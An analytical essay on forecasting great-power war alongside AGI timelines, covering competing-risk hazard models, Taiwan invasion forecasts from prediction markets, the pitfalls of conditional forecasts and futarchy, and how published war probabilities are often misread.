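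Takeoff speed does appear in a tree of scenarios that the authors used to divide up the 26%. They gave a fast takeoff a 50% chance if competition is intense and a 30% chance if it is mild, which is a sensible way to handle two quantities that depend on each other. But these percentages are conditional on a catastrophe happening, so a forecaster shouldn't use them as the chance of a fast takeoff in general.

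The inputs are mostly judgement. The authors expected the Metaculus figures to be hugely uncertain, and they noted that reviewers using another framework of this kind had given answers that differed by a factor of about a million. Replying to a comment, they accepted that they should have talked to at least a few researchers instead of relying so much on published work.

War can't be separated out of the estimate. The closest the authors come to a separate figure for war is a discussion of nuclear winter, the global cooling that could follow a large nuclear war. They cite earlier work that put the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.38% a year, and the chance of an exchange causing a severe nuclear winter at 11%. Over the 47 years to 2070, those figures imply about a 16% chance of an exchange and a 2% chance of a severe nuclear winter. The authors think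 AGI would raise the risk considerably, even with people still in control of it, but they don't estimate by how much. Subtracting 2% from the 16.9% in the table wouldn't separate out war, because the 2% doesn't include AGI's effect.

The 16.9% is also not an upper limit on the chance of great-power war. A conventional war over Taiwan with 20,000 deaths would count as a great-power war but be far too small to count as a global catastrophe. A war could also fall under the first row of the table, if generals gave an AGI command of their forces and then lost control of it. Separating out the chance of war would have required a tree that began with all possible futures, not only the catastrophic ones, and had a branch for whether a great-power war breaks out.

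## Wars that come first and change the date of AGI

Those averages made the chance of war depend on when AGI arrived, but left out the possibility that a war could change the arrival date. Most of the world's advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and if China invaded the island before AGI arrived, AGI might come years later than currently forecast.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a forum essay, argues that AI forecasters mostly leave out wars that could start before AGI. Their scenarios usually have the United States and China fight over AI itself. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan only because the United States has more computing power. But Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone there worried about AGI. Its leaders may want to act before slower growth and an ageing population weaken China relative to the United States. Xi Jinping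 is also in his seventies and would probably like to take the island in his lifetime.

### Whichever comes first

Statisticians call such events competing risks, because whichever happens first changes the chance of the other. A man who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 70. A better treatment for heart disease therefore leads to more deaths from cancer, even though it doesn't cause cancer.

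Suppose the hazard of war is 4% a year and the hazard of AGI arriving is 10% a year. While neither has happened, the combined hazard is 14% a year, and war accounts for 4/14 of it. If w is the hazard of war and a is the hazard of AGI, the chance that war comes first within T years is

w / (w + a) × (1 − e^(−(w + a)T)).

Over five years, the probability that war comes first is 4/14 × (1 − e^(−0.7)), or 14.4%. The probability that AGI comes first is 36.0%, and the probability that neither happens is 49.7%.

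Now suppose that any war delays AGI beyond the five years. If AGI arrives within five years, the chance that a war came before it is zero, because a war would have delayed it. If AGI doesn't arrive within five years, the chance that there has been a war is 14.4 / 64.0, or 22.5%.

The gap between zero and 22.5% is a selection effect, not evidence that early AGI prevents war. The futures with early AGI are the ones in which no war came first and delayed it, just as a survey of people aged 100 includes nobody who died in a car crash at 30. Also counting wars after AGI narrows the gap but doesn't close it, even though AGI has no effect on war in this example. If the hazard of war stays at 4% a year after AGI arrives, the chance of a war at some point in the five years is 10.4% with AGI and 22.5% without it.

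Shorter timelines leave less time for a war to come first. At an AGI hazard of 50% a year (even odds of AGI within 17 months), the 14.4% falls to 6.9%. Shorter timelines therefore weaken the essay's argument, which assumed that many forecasters expected a takeoff in the 2030s. Daniel Kokotajlo commented that this misrepresented him, and the essay now attributes the later dates only to some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project has more recently moved towards 2027, which weakens the argument further.

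### How likely an invasion of Taiwan is

The essay quotes Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money, as giving a 22% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and a 37% chance of one before 2030. It doesn't date these figures, but they are probably from the six months after December 2025, because the essay gives Xi's age as 72 and its author's replies refer to the AI Futures Project's model of that month. The 22% is probably from Manifold's *Will China attempt to invade Taiwan by the end of 2027?*, which counts a Chinese military attack intended to invade Taiwan and excludes limited conflicts. A Manifold question about an invasion before 2030 requires at least 1,000 Chinese military personnel to deploy to Taiwan to bring the main island under Beijing's rule.

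Forecasters on casens's Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) gave a 20% chance of an invasion by 2028 in July 2025. By late October, 858 forecasters had lowered that to 15%. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 was 15.5% in June 2026, according to TradingPedia's *Crude Falls as Iran Peace Hopes Grow, Taiwan in Focus* (2026).

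| Forecast | Event | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2025 | Full-scale invasion by 2028 | 20% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | Full-scale invasion by 2035 | 41% |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Full-scale invasion by 2028 | 15% |
| Manifold, probably early 2026 | Attack intended to invade, by the end of 2027 | 22% |
| Manifold, probably early 2026 | 1,000 troops sent to take the main island, before 2030 | 37% |
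| Polymarket, June 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 15.5% |

The market price of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by a fixed date can fall simply because less time remains. Polymarket's price for an invasion during 2026 was 13% in January, according to Asianet Newsable's *A New Crypto Wallet Is Wagering Big On A China–Taiwan Conflict* (2026), and 7% on 8 May, according to dnoticias.pt's *Possível invasão de Taiwan pela China ainda em 2026 move milhões* (2026). If the monthly risk had stayed constant, four months without an invasion would alone have cut the price from 13% to about 9%.

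American officials sound calmer than market traders. In March 2026 the intelligence agencies judged that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, according to Reuters' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. Both can be true, because a country can prepare for a war it doesn't intend to start. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agencies saw no "fixed timeline" for unification and thought Chinese officials recognised a high risk that an invasion would fail.

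The danger of war may grow later. The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026) reports that American officials think China may consider force if Taiwan's pro-independence party wins again in 2028. In the three-rate model, the order of the dangerous years made no difference to the total risk of war. The order does affect the chance of a war before AGI, because AGI may arrive before the dangerous years begin. If the hazard of war is 1% a year for two years and 6% for the next three, instead of 4% throughout, that chance falls from 14.4% to 13.3%. If the hazard of AGI is 50% a year, it falls from 6.9% to 4.4%.

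An invasion of Taiwan would become a great-power war only if the United States or another great power fought China. In July 2021, six superforecasters gave a median 75% chance that the United States would try to sink Chinese ships if China invaded. Metaculus's 41% chance of an invasion by 2035 implies a hazard of about 5.6% a year, and three-quarters of that is 4.2%. This is close to the 4% in the example but more than twice the rate implied by Metaculus's forecast for a US–China war.

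Chip supplies could also stop without a great-power war if China blockaded Taiwan, or invaded it while the United States stayed out. In October 2025, the combined forecast from 86 Metaculus forecasters was a 40% chance of a full-scale blockade by 2030 and a 70% chance by 2035. A forecaster therefore needs separate hazard rates for great-power war and for events that delay AGI, and the second should be higher.

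### What a war would do to AI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) describes how fragile production is at TSMC, Taiwan's most important chipmaker. TSMC's factories depend on a steady supply of foreign materials, spare parts and software support, and the company's chairman has said that an invasion would leave them inoperable. Taiwanese staff might wreck the machines or refuse to work, and foreign suppliers might disable software remotely. Even if China captured the factories intact, sanctions could keep their chips from Western companies. Other manufacturers would need years to replace TSMC's output, because they have little spare capacity and chips designed for one factory's process have to be adapted to another's.

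Estimates of the damage vary widely. The essay cites a report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion that predicts chip production would stay at the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. Fifteen years is hard to believe for AI, because AI developers could outbid most other users for whatever chips remained. American production is also growing, and TSMC already has a factory running in Arizona.

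The delay to AGI also depends on how many chips companies already have. Suppose AGI needs eight times today's computing power, and computing power doubles every year, so AGI is three years away. If a war a year from now stops all new supply for 20 months, AGI comes 20 months late. If AGI needs only twice today's computing power, the same war comes too late to delay it, unless data centres are also destroyed or their chips are taken for military use.

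A war could instead speed up AI. Leaders who had ignored AGI might start to take it seriously, and the essay describes a scenario in which governments run secret projects with little room for safety research. The American government might merge its AI companies and give them priority for chips, power and staff. But a government fighting over Taiwan would urgently need AI for drones, targeting and code-breaking, and that work wouldn't necessarily bring it closer to AGI. The United States and China might also attack each other's chip factories and data centres. On balance, a delay seems more likely, at least while so many chips come from Taiwan.

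The next table again uses hazards of 4% for war and 10% for AGI. The chance that war comes first within five years is 14.4% in every row, because it doesn't depend on what happens after the war begins.

| Effect of war on AGI's yearly hazard | Chance of AGI within five years | Chance of a war before AGI, given AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it to zero for the rest of the five years | 36.0% | 0% |
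| Cuts it to zero for 20 months | 37.7% | 4.5% |
| None | 39.3% | 8.6% |
| Doubles it | 41.8% | 13.9% |

Even if war has no effect on AGI, the chance of a war before AGI is only 8.6% when AGI arrives within five years, because there is less time for a war to come first. The 39.3% in that row is also what a forecaster who ignored war would predict. If war rules out AGI for the rest of the period, that forecast is 3.3 percentage points too high. The correction is small, but the essay is right that forecasters who leave it out should say so.

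It is unclear which country would gain from a war over Taiwan. The United States would lose Taiwanese chips, but China depends on them too and would also lose the American chips it buys or smuggles. The American lead might survive, and China might still have a motive for a preventive war. A settlement could reduce both the lead and the motive if Washington agreed to sell China more chips. An American government that didn't yet take AGI seriously might not see those sales as a great concession.

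### Given AGI, or because of AGI

The examples so far have left the hazard of war unchanged after AGI arrives. Suppose instead that AGI doubles it to 8% a year, and that a war before AGI still rules out AGI for the rest of the five years. The chance of war over the whole period is then 21.4%, but that figure doesn't answer any of these questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is war within five years if AGI arrives in that time? | 19.5%, compared with 22.5% if it doesn't |
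| What happens to the risk of war if AGI's arrival hazard doubles to 20% a year? | It rises from 21.4% to 23.7% |
| How likely is a war fought over AGI? | 7.1%, if AGI is the cause of a quarter of the wars before it arrives and half of those after |

The first answer makes early AGI look slightly safer than late AGI, even though AGI doubles the hazard of war, because the selection effect outweighs the added hazard. Someone deciding whether to speed up AI development needs the second answer, which shows that doing so would raise the risk. For the third, a forecaster has to judge why governments would fight, and people might disagree about that even after a war. An invasion of Taiwan, for example, could be about both national unification and chips.

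If AGI instead made war impossible, doubling its arrival hazard would lower the chance of war from 14.4% to 11.6%, a real benefit of earlier AGI. The chance of a war before AGI, given AGI within five years, would still be zero, as it was when AGI had no effect on war. We therefore can't use that conditional probability to tell whether earlier AGI would reduce the chance of war.

The same problem has led to a long argument about prediction markets. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, in which a government chooses between policies using conditional markets. One market might estimate unemployment if a tax passes, and another if it fails. Once the government decides, the bets in the market for the rejected option are cancelled.

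Dynomight's *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022) argued that conditional prediction markets have all the weaknesses of observational studies. A later Dynomight post, *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, explains that a 90% chance of A given B means that someone who observes B should expect A nine times in ten, but it doesn't give the chance of A for someone who makes B happen. Anders_H's *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015) had already used the 2016 American presidential election to show how a society that relied on these markets could make the wrong choice.

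In June 2026, 19 forecasters answering Metaculus' *China Disavows Force in Taiwan Reunification?* put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at 10% if China disavowed force and 41% if it didn't. A disavowal might reduce the danger a little by making an invasion more embarrassing. But most of the gap probably reflects what a disavowal would reveal about China's plans, since China would be most likely to make one if it had already decided not to invade. A promise made under American pressure might therefore barely change the risk.

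Bolton Bailey turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, which has a 59% chance of being heads. A day before trading ends, the traders learn which side coin B lands on. The organiser then flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays a dollar for heads, and refunds bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice for anyone who has to pick in advance, but traders bid far more for coin B because a bet on it would usually count only if B was certain to land heads. If B turned out to be the tails coin, its price would fall, the organiser would flip A, and B's buyers would get refunds.

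Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the price of B is biased but thinks the bias can be avoided. It appears when traders set a price, new information arrives, and someone then uses that information to decide. He would let people with the same information as the decision-maker trade in the market, and have the decision-maker announce the time of the decision just before making it. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the organiser can open a new market before each possible date, with waiting as one of the options. Choosing at random also removes the bias, because a random choice reveals nothing about the world.

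Hanson's remedies could work for a narrow decision about AI. Traders could estimate the chance of war both if the American government suspended its largest training runs on a given day and if it didn't. But no single decision sets the date AGI arrives. After someone forecasts the chance of war given AGI by 2035, years of developments in Taiwan, chip supplies and the AGI race can affect whether AGI arrives by then. Hanson warns about this sequence, and no government will choose AGI's arrival date at random to avoid the problem. Such a forecast is still useful for knowing what to expect if AGI comes early, but estimating the effect of bringing AGI forward requires a model of how war and AGI affect each other.

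### War in an earlier AGI forecast

Unusually, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put a number on war's effect on AGI. They entered their paper in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest, which asked for the chance of AGI by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost. They multiplied the probabilities of ten steps, each conditional on the ones before it, and got 0.4%.

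They put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay AGI past that date at 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of a delay, and so a 70% chance of none. Most of the 40% comes from the risk of conflict over Taiwan. In 2021, the six superforecasters gave a 14% chance of a China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years, which becomes 36% over 15 years at a constant rate. No such conflict happened in those first five years, though this is weak evidence against a 14% forecast.

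Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would instinctively have put the probability of a war over Taiwan at about 30% and of a global war at 10%. They raised their estimate because they expected the approach of AGI to make war more likely.

They were also right to condition on the world being on course for AGI. Their 40% is the chance of war in such a world, including cases where the war then delays or prevents AGI. If they had conditioned on AGI actually arriving by 2043, they would have excluded all the wars that delayed it past that date, the wars whose risk they wanted to measure.

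War makes little difference to their conclusion because the other steps are so unlikely. Removing the risk of war raises their estimate of the chance of AGI from 0.4% to about 0.6%. They gave only a 16% chance that AGI would become cheap enough to run, at less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of a human worker, and a 40% chance that AI would learn tasks faster than people do. Someone who otherwise gives AGI a 50% chance would lower that to 35% using the same war estimate.

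The deadline in "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" is still 17 years away, so progress since 2023 can't prove the forecast wrong, but it makes the 0.4% estimate look far too low. The probabilities the paper gives for better algorithms and faster learning now look too pessimistic, given how much research and programming AI already does. But setting both to 100% raises the result to only 1.7%. The cost estimate relies on a guess, based on the human brain, about how much computing power AGI needs, and the abilities of AI on today's chips suggest that it needs less. Raising the probability of that step to 80% as well brings the result to 8%. Leaving out the step for cheap robots brings it to 14%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI doesn't require that step, since it covers only non-physical work.

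Shorter timelines also lower the chance that a war delays AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if AGI came by 2043, it would probably come near the end of the period, leaving nearly 20 years for a war to interrupt it. They advised anyone who expected AGI within five or ten years to lower their estimate of that chance substantially. At a constant rate, a 40% chance of war over 19 years works out to about 2.7% a year, or 13% over five years. If three-quarters of those wars still delayed AGI past the forecaster's deadline, the chance of a delay would be about 9% instead of 30%.

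## What published war figures are conditional on

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explained the assumptions behind their 40% chance of war, so readers can tell how to use it. Most published war figures come with less explanation. People who quote them usually give the event and the percentage but leave out the condition, the deadline or the date of the forecast.

### The main figures

The Metaculus forecast for a war between the United States and China before 2035 fell from 17% in June 2023 to 9% in December 2024, when the question by MetaculusOutlooks and TomL had 433 forecasters. It had risen to 12% by about September 2025, according to a list beside a question by havlickova.blanka (2021), and to 15% by November. Only 12 forecasters joined between September and November, so most of that last rise must come from people who revised their forecasts or from the extra weight Metaculus gives to recent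 ones.

The September list also updates the evidence behind Clare's forecast of one in three. In 2023, the Metaculus figures for three possible wars implied a 20% to 46% chance that at least one would happen. In the September list, the chance of a China–India war is down from 19% to 12%, and the chance of a US–Russia war is down from 20% to 9%. With a US–China war at 12%, the same calculation gives a range of 12% to about 30%. Clare's forecast was near the middle of the 2023 range but is slightly above the new one.

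One of Metaculus's two questions about a third world war is set five years after AGI. Its median forecast was 10% in 2024 and had fallen to 8% by November 2025, when that figure was shown beside will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (2024). The 2024 mean was 13.5%, because some forecasters gave much higher figures.

The other question has no AGI condition and far more forecasters. By September 2026, about 3,300 people had answered Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?*, putting the chance at 22%. The definition, reproduced in Manifold's *When will "World War Three" start?*, requires that the war kill at least 10 million people and involve countries with at least 30% of world output or half the world's population. The United States and China together produce about a third of world output, so a war between them could easily meet the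 second requirement but kill far fewer than 10 million people.

Lower thresholds produce much higher figures. In January 2025, people answering Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of China...* gave a 44.5% chance that fighting between the two countries would kill 100 or more people before 2050. By October, a list beside Metaculus' *Will a new war or a substantial escalation to a previous war* (2025) put the chance at 49%. *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, September 2022) reported that a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters gave a 19% chance of an air or sea incident between American and Chinese forces causing military casualties before 2028.

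In Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, traders in October 2025 gave a 59% chance that before 2030 one state would attack or threaten to attack another explicitly because of the other's progress in AI.

Other estimates come from surveys of experts. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. More than 40% expected another world war within ten years, meaning a conflict among great powers on several fronts, and 58% expected AGI by 2036. In the previous year's survey, *Welcome to 2035* (Atlantic Council, 2025), 40% expected a world war.

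| Source | Event and period | Condition | Figure | Date and number of people | Is AI already included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaculusOutlooks and TomL | US–China war before 2035 | None | 15% | November 2025, 575 | Yes |
| Metaculus | US–China conflict with at least 100 deaths before 2050 | None | 49% | October 2025, 87 | Yes |
| Metaculus | World war with at least 10 million deaths before 2050 | None | 22% | September 2026, about 3,300 | Yes |
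| Metaculus | World war, as of five years after AGI | AGI arrives and doesn't cause extinction | 10% | 2024, 36 | Yes |
| will_aldred | The same | The same | 8% | November 2025, 60 | Yes |
| Wehsener and colleagues | US–China air or sea incident before 2028 | None | 19% | September 2022, a professional team | Yes |
| Manifold | Attack or threat over AI before 2030 | None | 59% | October 2025, 10 | Covers only AI |
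| Aylward and colleagues | World war within ten years | None | Over 40% of respondents | November–December 2025, 447 | Yes, but not a probability |

The last column is "yes" in nearly every row because people who forecast war unconditionally include whatever effects they expect AI to have. Metaculus users list "AGI/ASI coming soon" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) among the reasons for their 22% forecast. Clare's weighted calculation from past wars is a rare estimate that leaves AI out.

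### What the rules count

The 8% for a world war five years after AGI assumes that AGI doesn't cause human extinction, although the question's title doesn't mention this. The assumption applies to every question in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* series (2024) unless otherwise stated. Metaculus reports that in October 2026, 168 users put the chance of extinction within five years of AGI at 1%, which would make the assumption nearly irrelevant to the overall chance of war. The person who announced the series in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus* put the chance of doom at around 60%. Anyone who shared that view and accepted the 8% would have an overall chance of 0.4 × 8% = 3.2%, plus the chance that a world war and extinction both happen.

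The meaning of the 8% forecast also depends on whether a war before AGI counts. Read literally, the title's phrase "will have been" a World War III includes one that starts before AGI. The 22% chance of a world war before 2050 works out to about 1.07% a year. If AGI arrives in November 2030, five years after the 8% forecast was made, that rate gives a 10.1% chance of a world war in the ten years to November 2035 and a 5.2% chance in the last five of them. The forecast is therefore slightly below the 10.1% on the literal reading, but more than 50% above the 5.2% if only wars after AGI count. The same figure could be used to support either side of an argument about whether AGI makes war more likely.

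The deadline raises a similar problem. The series ends on 2 January 2036, and at least two of its questions close the day before: the one about AI companies as military powers, and will_aldred's *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (2024). If the World War III question also closes then, AGI must arrive by the start of 2031 for the five years to end in time. In October 2026, the median date for AGI on Metaculus was 8 November 2030, which implies an almost even chance that AGI will arrive too late.

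The meaning of the 8% then depends on how Metaculus handles the question if AGI arrives after the start of 2031. If it cancels the question, 8% is the chance of a world war if AGI arrives by that date. If it extends the deadline, the 8% applies to AGI arriving at any date. If it resolves the question as "no", about half of all futures would automatically count as peaceful, and an 8% forecast would imply a chance of about 16% if AGI arrives by the original deadline.

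Some figures also depend on whether the public finds out. Wehsener and colleagues' forecasters estimated how likely each country was to build neural networks into its nuclear command systems by 2028, but a "yes" also required public reports of it by 2038. One forecaster put the chance of building them in at 70% for China and 60% for the United States, but the chance that the public would learn of it at only 15% for China and 35% for the United States. Multiplying gives 10.5% for China and 21% for the United States, so the order reverses. A forecast of sabotage against AI projects would have the same weakness, because a government that ruins a rival's training run has a strong reason to keep it secret.

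### Four correct answers from one model

Even when the rules are clear, a single set of beliefs gives several figures. The three-rate model has a baseline risk of 1% a year and a three-year window that adds 5 points a year. All these answers come from it:

| Figure | What it is the chance of |
|---|---|
| 16.5% | War during the window, if the world is at peace when it opens |
| 18.1% | War within 20 years, if no window opens in that time |
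| 25.0% | War within 20 years, if the whole window has a 60% chance of falling within them and otherwise none of it does |
| 29.5% | War within 20 years, if the whole window falls within them |

A newspaper could report any of these figures as "the chance of great-power war" without making an arithmetical mistake. The same figure can also mean different things. The model gives 18.1% both for 20 years without a window and for a five-year period that contains the whole window.

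### How people misread them

Dropping a condition distorts short forecasts the most. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the whole window falls within the next five years, and that otherwise none of it does. The five-year chance of war is then 7.5%. Shortening "18.1% if the window comes in the next five years" to "18.1%" would overstate the risk by more than a factor of two.

People sometimes apply the condition twice. The 25.0% already accounts for the 60% chance that the window falls within the period. Multiplying it by 60% again gives 15.0%, which is impossible in a model where the window only adds risk, because it is lower than the 18.1% for a world with no window. Multiplying 29.5% by 60% gives 17.7%, which is also too low because it leaves out the chance of war if there is no window.

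The forecast chance of a war before a fixed date can fall even as the yearly risk rises, because later forecasts cover fewer years. The forecast chance of a US–China war before 2035 fell from 17% in June 2023 to 15% in November 2025, but the first figure covered eleven and a half years and the second only nine. Converted to yearly rates, the risk rose from 1.6% to 1.8%. The forecast chance of a world war before 2050 rose only from 20% in March 2023 to 22% in September 2026, but the yearly rate rose by more than a quarter.

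Another mistake is to add a figure for AI to a baseline that already includes one. The 22% chance of a world war before 2050 corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.25. Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters included 0.05 of that because of AGI. If a reader who independently thinks AGI adds 0.05 then adds it to their total, she counts AGI twice and gets a 25.8% chance of war, almost four points too high.

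People may also mistake the risk inside the window for a permanent one. A hazard of 6% a year correctly gives a 16.5% chance of war over the three-year window. Applying it to all 20 years gives 69.9%, compared with 29.5% if the hazard is elevated only during the window.

Threats, sabotage and war need separate figures, because each is much more common than the next. Manifold's 59% includes a mere threat by a head of state. Suppose one case in five goes beyond a threat, and one in ten of those leads to a great-power war (both shares are invented). The chance of war from this route would then be 0.59 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 1.2%. The 59% isn't an upper limit on the chance of war either, because the attacker has to say openly that AI is the reason. That excludes secret sabotage and most imaginable wars over Taiwan. A cyberattack might not count even if a government publicly claimed responsibility,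 because the rules use a United Nations definition of aggression that is about armed force.

The gap between forecasts of small clashes and of war is just as wide. In late 2025, Metaculus users gave a 49% chance of a US–China conflict with at least 100 deaths before 2050, and a 15% chance of a US–China war in the same period. If every such war kills at least 100 people, these figures imply that fewer than a third of the deadly conflicts would become wars. That fraction is very rough because the two forecasts came from small, different groups.

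Another mistake is to read the share of survey respondents who expect a war as the probability of war. If 40% of strategists expect a world war, the average probability across the whole group could be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. It would be near 20% if the 40% thought war barely more likely than not and the rest thought it impossible, and near 70% if the 40% were certain of war and the rest thought it slightly less likely than not.

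The Atlantic Council's two headline results can't be combined into a chance of war given AGI, either. Among respondents, 58% expect AGI by 2036 and just over 40% expect a world war, but the share who expect both could be anywhere from almost nobody to everyone who expects a war. Working out the overlap would require each respondent's answers to both questions.

### How far to trust conditional forecasts

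People find conditional questions hard, and researchers have seldom tested how well people answer them. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried at least to choose better conditional questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. Their topic was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but the method would work equally well for war.

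Each interviewee first gave a probability of extinction, then named earlier events that were reasonably likely, usually at least 10%, and would change that probability a lot. Linking such events gives a conditional tree, a diagram in which each event makes the final outcome more or less likely by some factor. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimate of extinction risk.

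The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much the answer is expected to change a forecast. A simple version for war is the average size of the change. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of war at 25%. Event A has a 20% chance of happening, and her forecast would be 41% if it happened and 21% if it didn't. Her forecast would change by an average of 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 percentage points. Event B would raise her forecast to 90%, but it has only a 1% chance of happening, so the average change is 1.3 points. Event A is therefore the better one to ask about, even though Event B would raise her forecast much more if it happened.

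McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from their interviews with the ten most popular suitable AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025). For answers due between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

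The scores were low even for the best questions. The top one, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, would remove about 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The best of the popular questions would remove 0.28%. If the same is true of war, a forecaster shouldn't expect any single early sign to reduce her uncertainty much.

The study measured how much people expect to change their minds, not whether their conditional forecasts are right, which nobody can check until the first questions resolve in 2030. The group was very small, and some forecasts were made in a minute or less. Most of the experts were very worried about AI, while the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so the two groups may have preferred different questions because of their expertise or just because of their starting opinions.

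There is more evidence about the accuracy of forecasts without conditions, though it covers only a few years. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 169 people who made predictions in 2022, and 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's forecast of war in the next few years, and it is weak evidence of how well either would do on conditional questions or questions with a 2050 deadline. The person who announced Metaculus's AGI series would basically defer to the site's crowd on short-term geopolitics, but would look at forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to certain long-term predictions.

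Some published war figures come from very few forecasters. will_aldred's *US SLCM 2030 → US-China war before 2035?* paired a question about American sea-launched cruise missiles with one about war. The forecast probability of war was 10% if the missile question resolved "yes" and 4% if it resolved "no". The difference is large, but it comes from only six people. Suppose their forecasts for "yes" were 2%, 4%, 5%, 15%, 20% and 30%, which have a median of 10%. Removing any one of the three highest forecasts would lower the median to 5%, and removing any one of the three lowest would raise it to 15%.

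The missile question resolved "yes", so Metaculus annulled the other half of the pair, and the 4% forecast can never be tested. Pairs about whether AGI arrives by 2035 will have the same problem, because only the forecast whose condition is met can be tested.

### Checking that the figures fit together

A reader can still check whether conditional forecasts are consistent with the unconditional one. By the law of total probability, the unconditional figure is a weighted average of the two conditional ones, so it must lie between them. Its position also determines the implied probability of the condition. The December 2024 forecast of a 9% chance of a US–China war lies between 4% and 10%. Before the missile question resolved, it would have implied a (9 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 83% chance of "yes", which is a possible belief, so the forecasts are consistent.

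Another pair of conditional forecasts is inconsistent with the main question's forecast. In will_aldred's *US Says Will Use Nukes to Defend Taiwan? → US-China war before 2035?* (2024), 22 people gave a 5% chance of war if the United States says it will use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, and 4.9% if it doesn't. The main question's forecast should therefore fall between 4.9% and 5%, but at about the same time, in November 2025, it was 15%. Old forecasts that people never updated don't fully explain the gap, because the main question's forecast was already 9% a year earlier.

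The figures most likely fail this test because 22 people answered one question and 575 answered the other. But a crowd can fail it even if the same people answer every question and each is consistent. For example, one forecaster might give AGI before 2035 a 90% chance, and war a 50% chance if AGI arrives by then and no chance if it doesn't. A second might give AGI a 10% chance, and war no chance if it arrives and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Each gives war a 45% chance overall. Their conditional forecasts average 25% both with and without AGI, far below their average overall forecast of 45%. A failed test therefore shows that readers can't combine the published figures, but not that any individual forecaster made a mistake.

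Forecasts with different deadlines must also be consistent. A war before 2036 is also a war before 2050, so the probability for 2050 can't be lower. Manifold's market on the start of a third world war, which had four traders, showed 60% for a war before 2036 and 50% for one before 2050. Almost every date showed exactly 50%, probably because that was the starting probability and nobody had traded on those dates.

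The best-supported figure in the table, a 22% chance of a world war, is also hard to reconcile with the others. In 2025 Metaculus users gave a 15% chance of a US–China war and a 9% chance of a US–Russia war before 2050, and a 12% chance of a China–India war by 2035. Together these imply at most a 36% chance of at least one such war. For the chance of a world war to be 22%, at least six in ten of these wars would have to kill 10 million people or more, unless world wars often start some other way. That share is very high, given how few wars between states have been so deadly. Either the 22% is too high or the figures for particular pairs are too low, and the much larger number of people behind the 22% doesn't settle which.

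### What a usable estimate has to state

A reader can combine or compare war estimates only if each one states:

- the event, the number of deaths it requires, and whether threats, sabotage or a blockade count;
- the first and last dates it covers, and the date of the forecast;
- any condition, including a definition of AGI and assumptions such as human survival;
- whether a war before AGI counts, and what happens if AGI hasn't arrived by the deadline;
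- the chance that the condition comes true, and the chance of war if it doesn't;
- whether the baseline already includes AI, and in which years the added risk falls;
- who made the forecast, how many of them there were, and whether the figure is one person's probability, a median or a share of respondents.

The model's 25.0% is the chance of at least one great-power war in the next 20 years, and all its inputs are invented. The baseline risk, which leaves out AGI, is 1% a year. The calculation uses a 60% chance that a three-year window adding 5 percentage points a year to that risk falls wholly within the 20 years, and a 40% chance that none of it does. The chance of war is 29.5% in the first case and 18.1% in the second. Both figures include wars before AGI.
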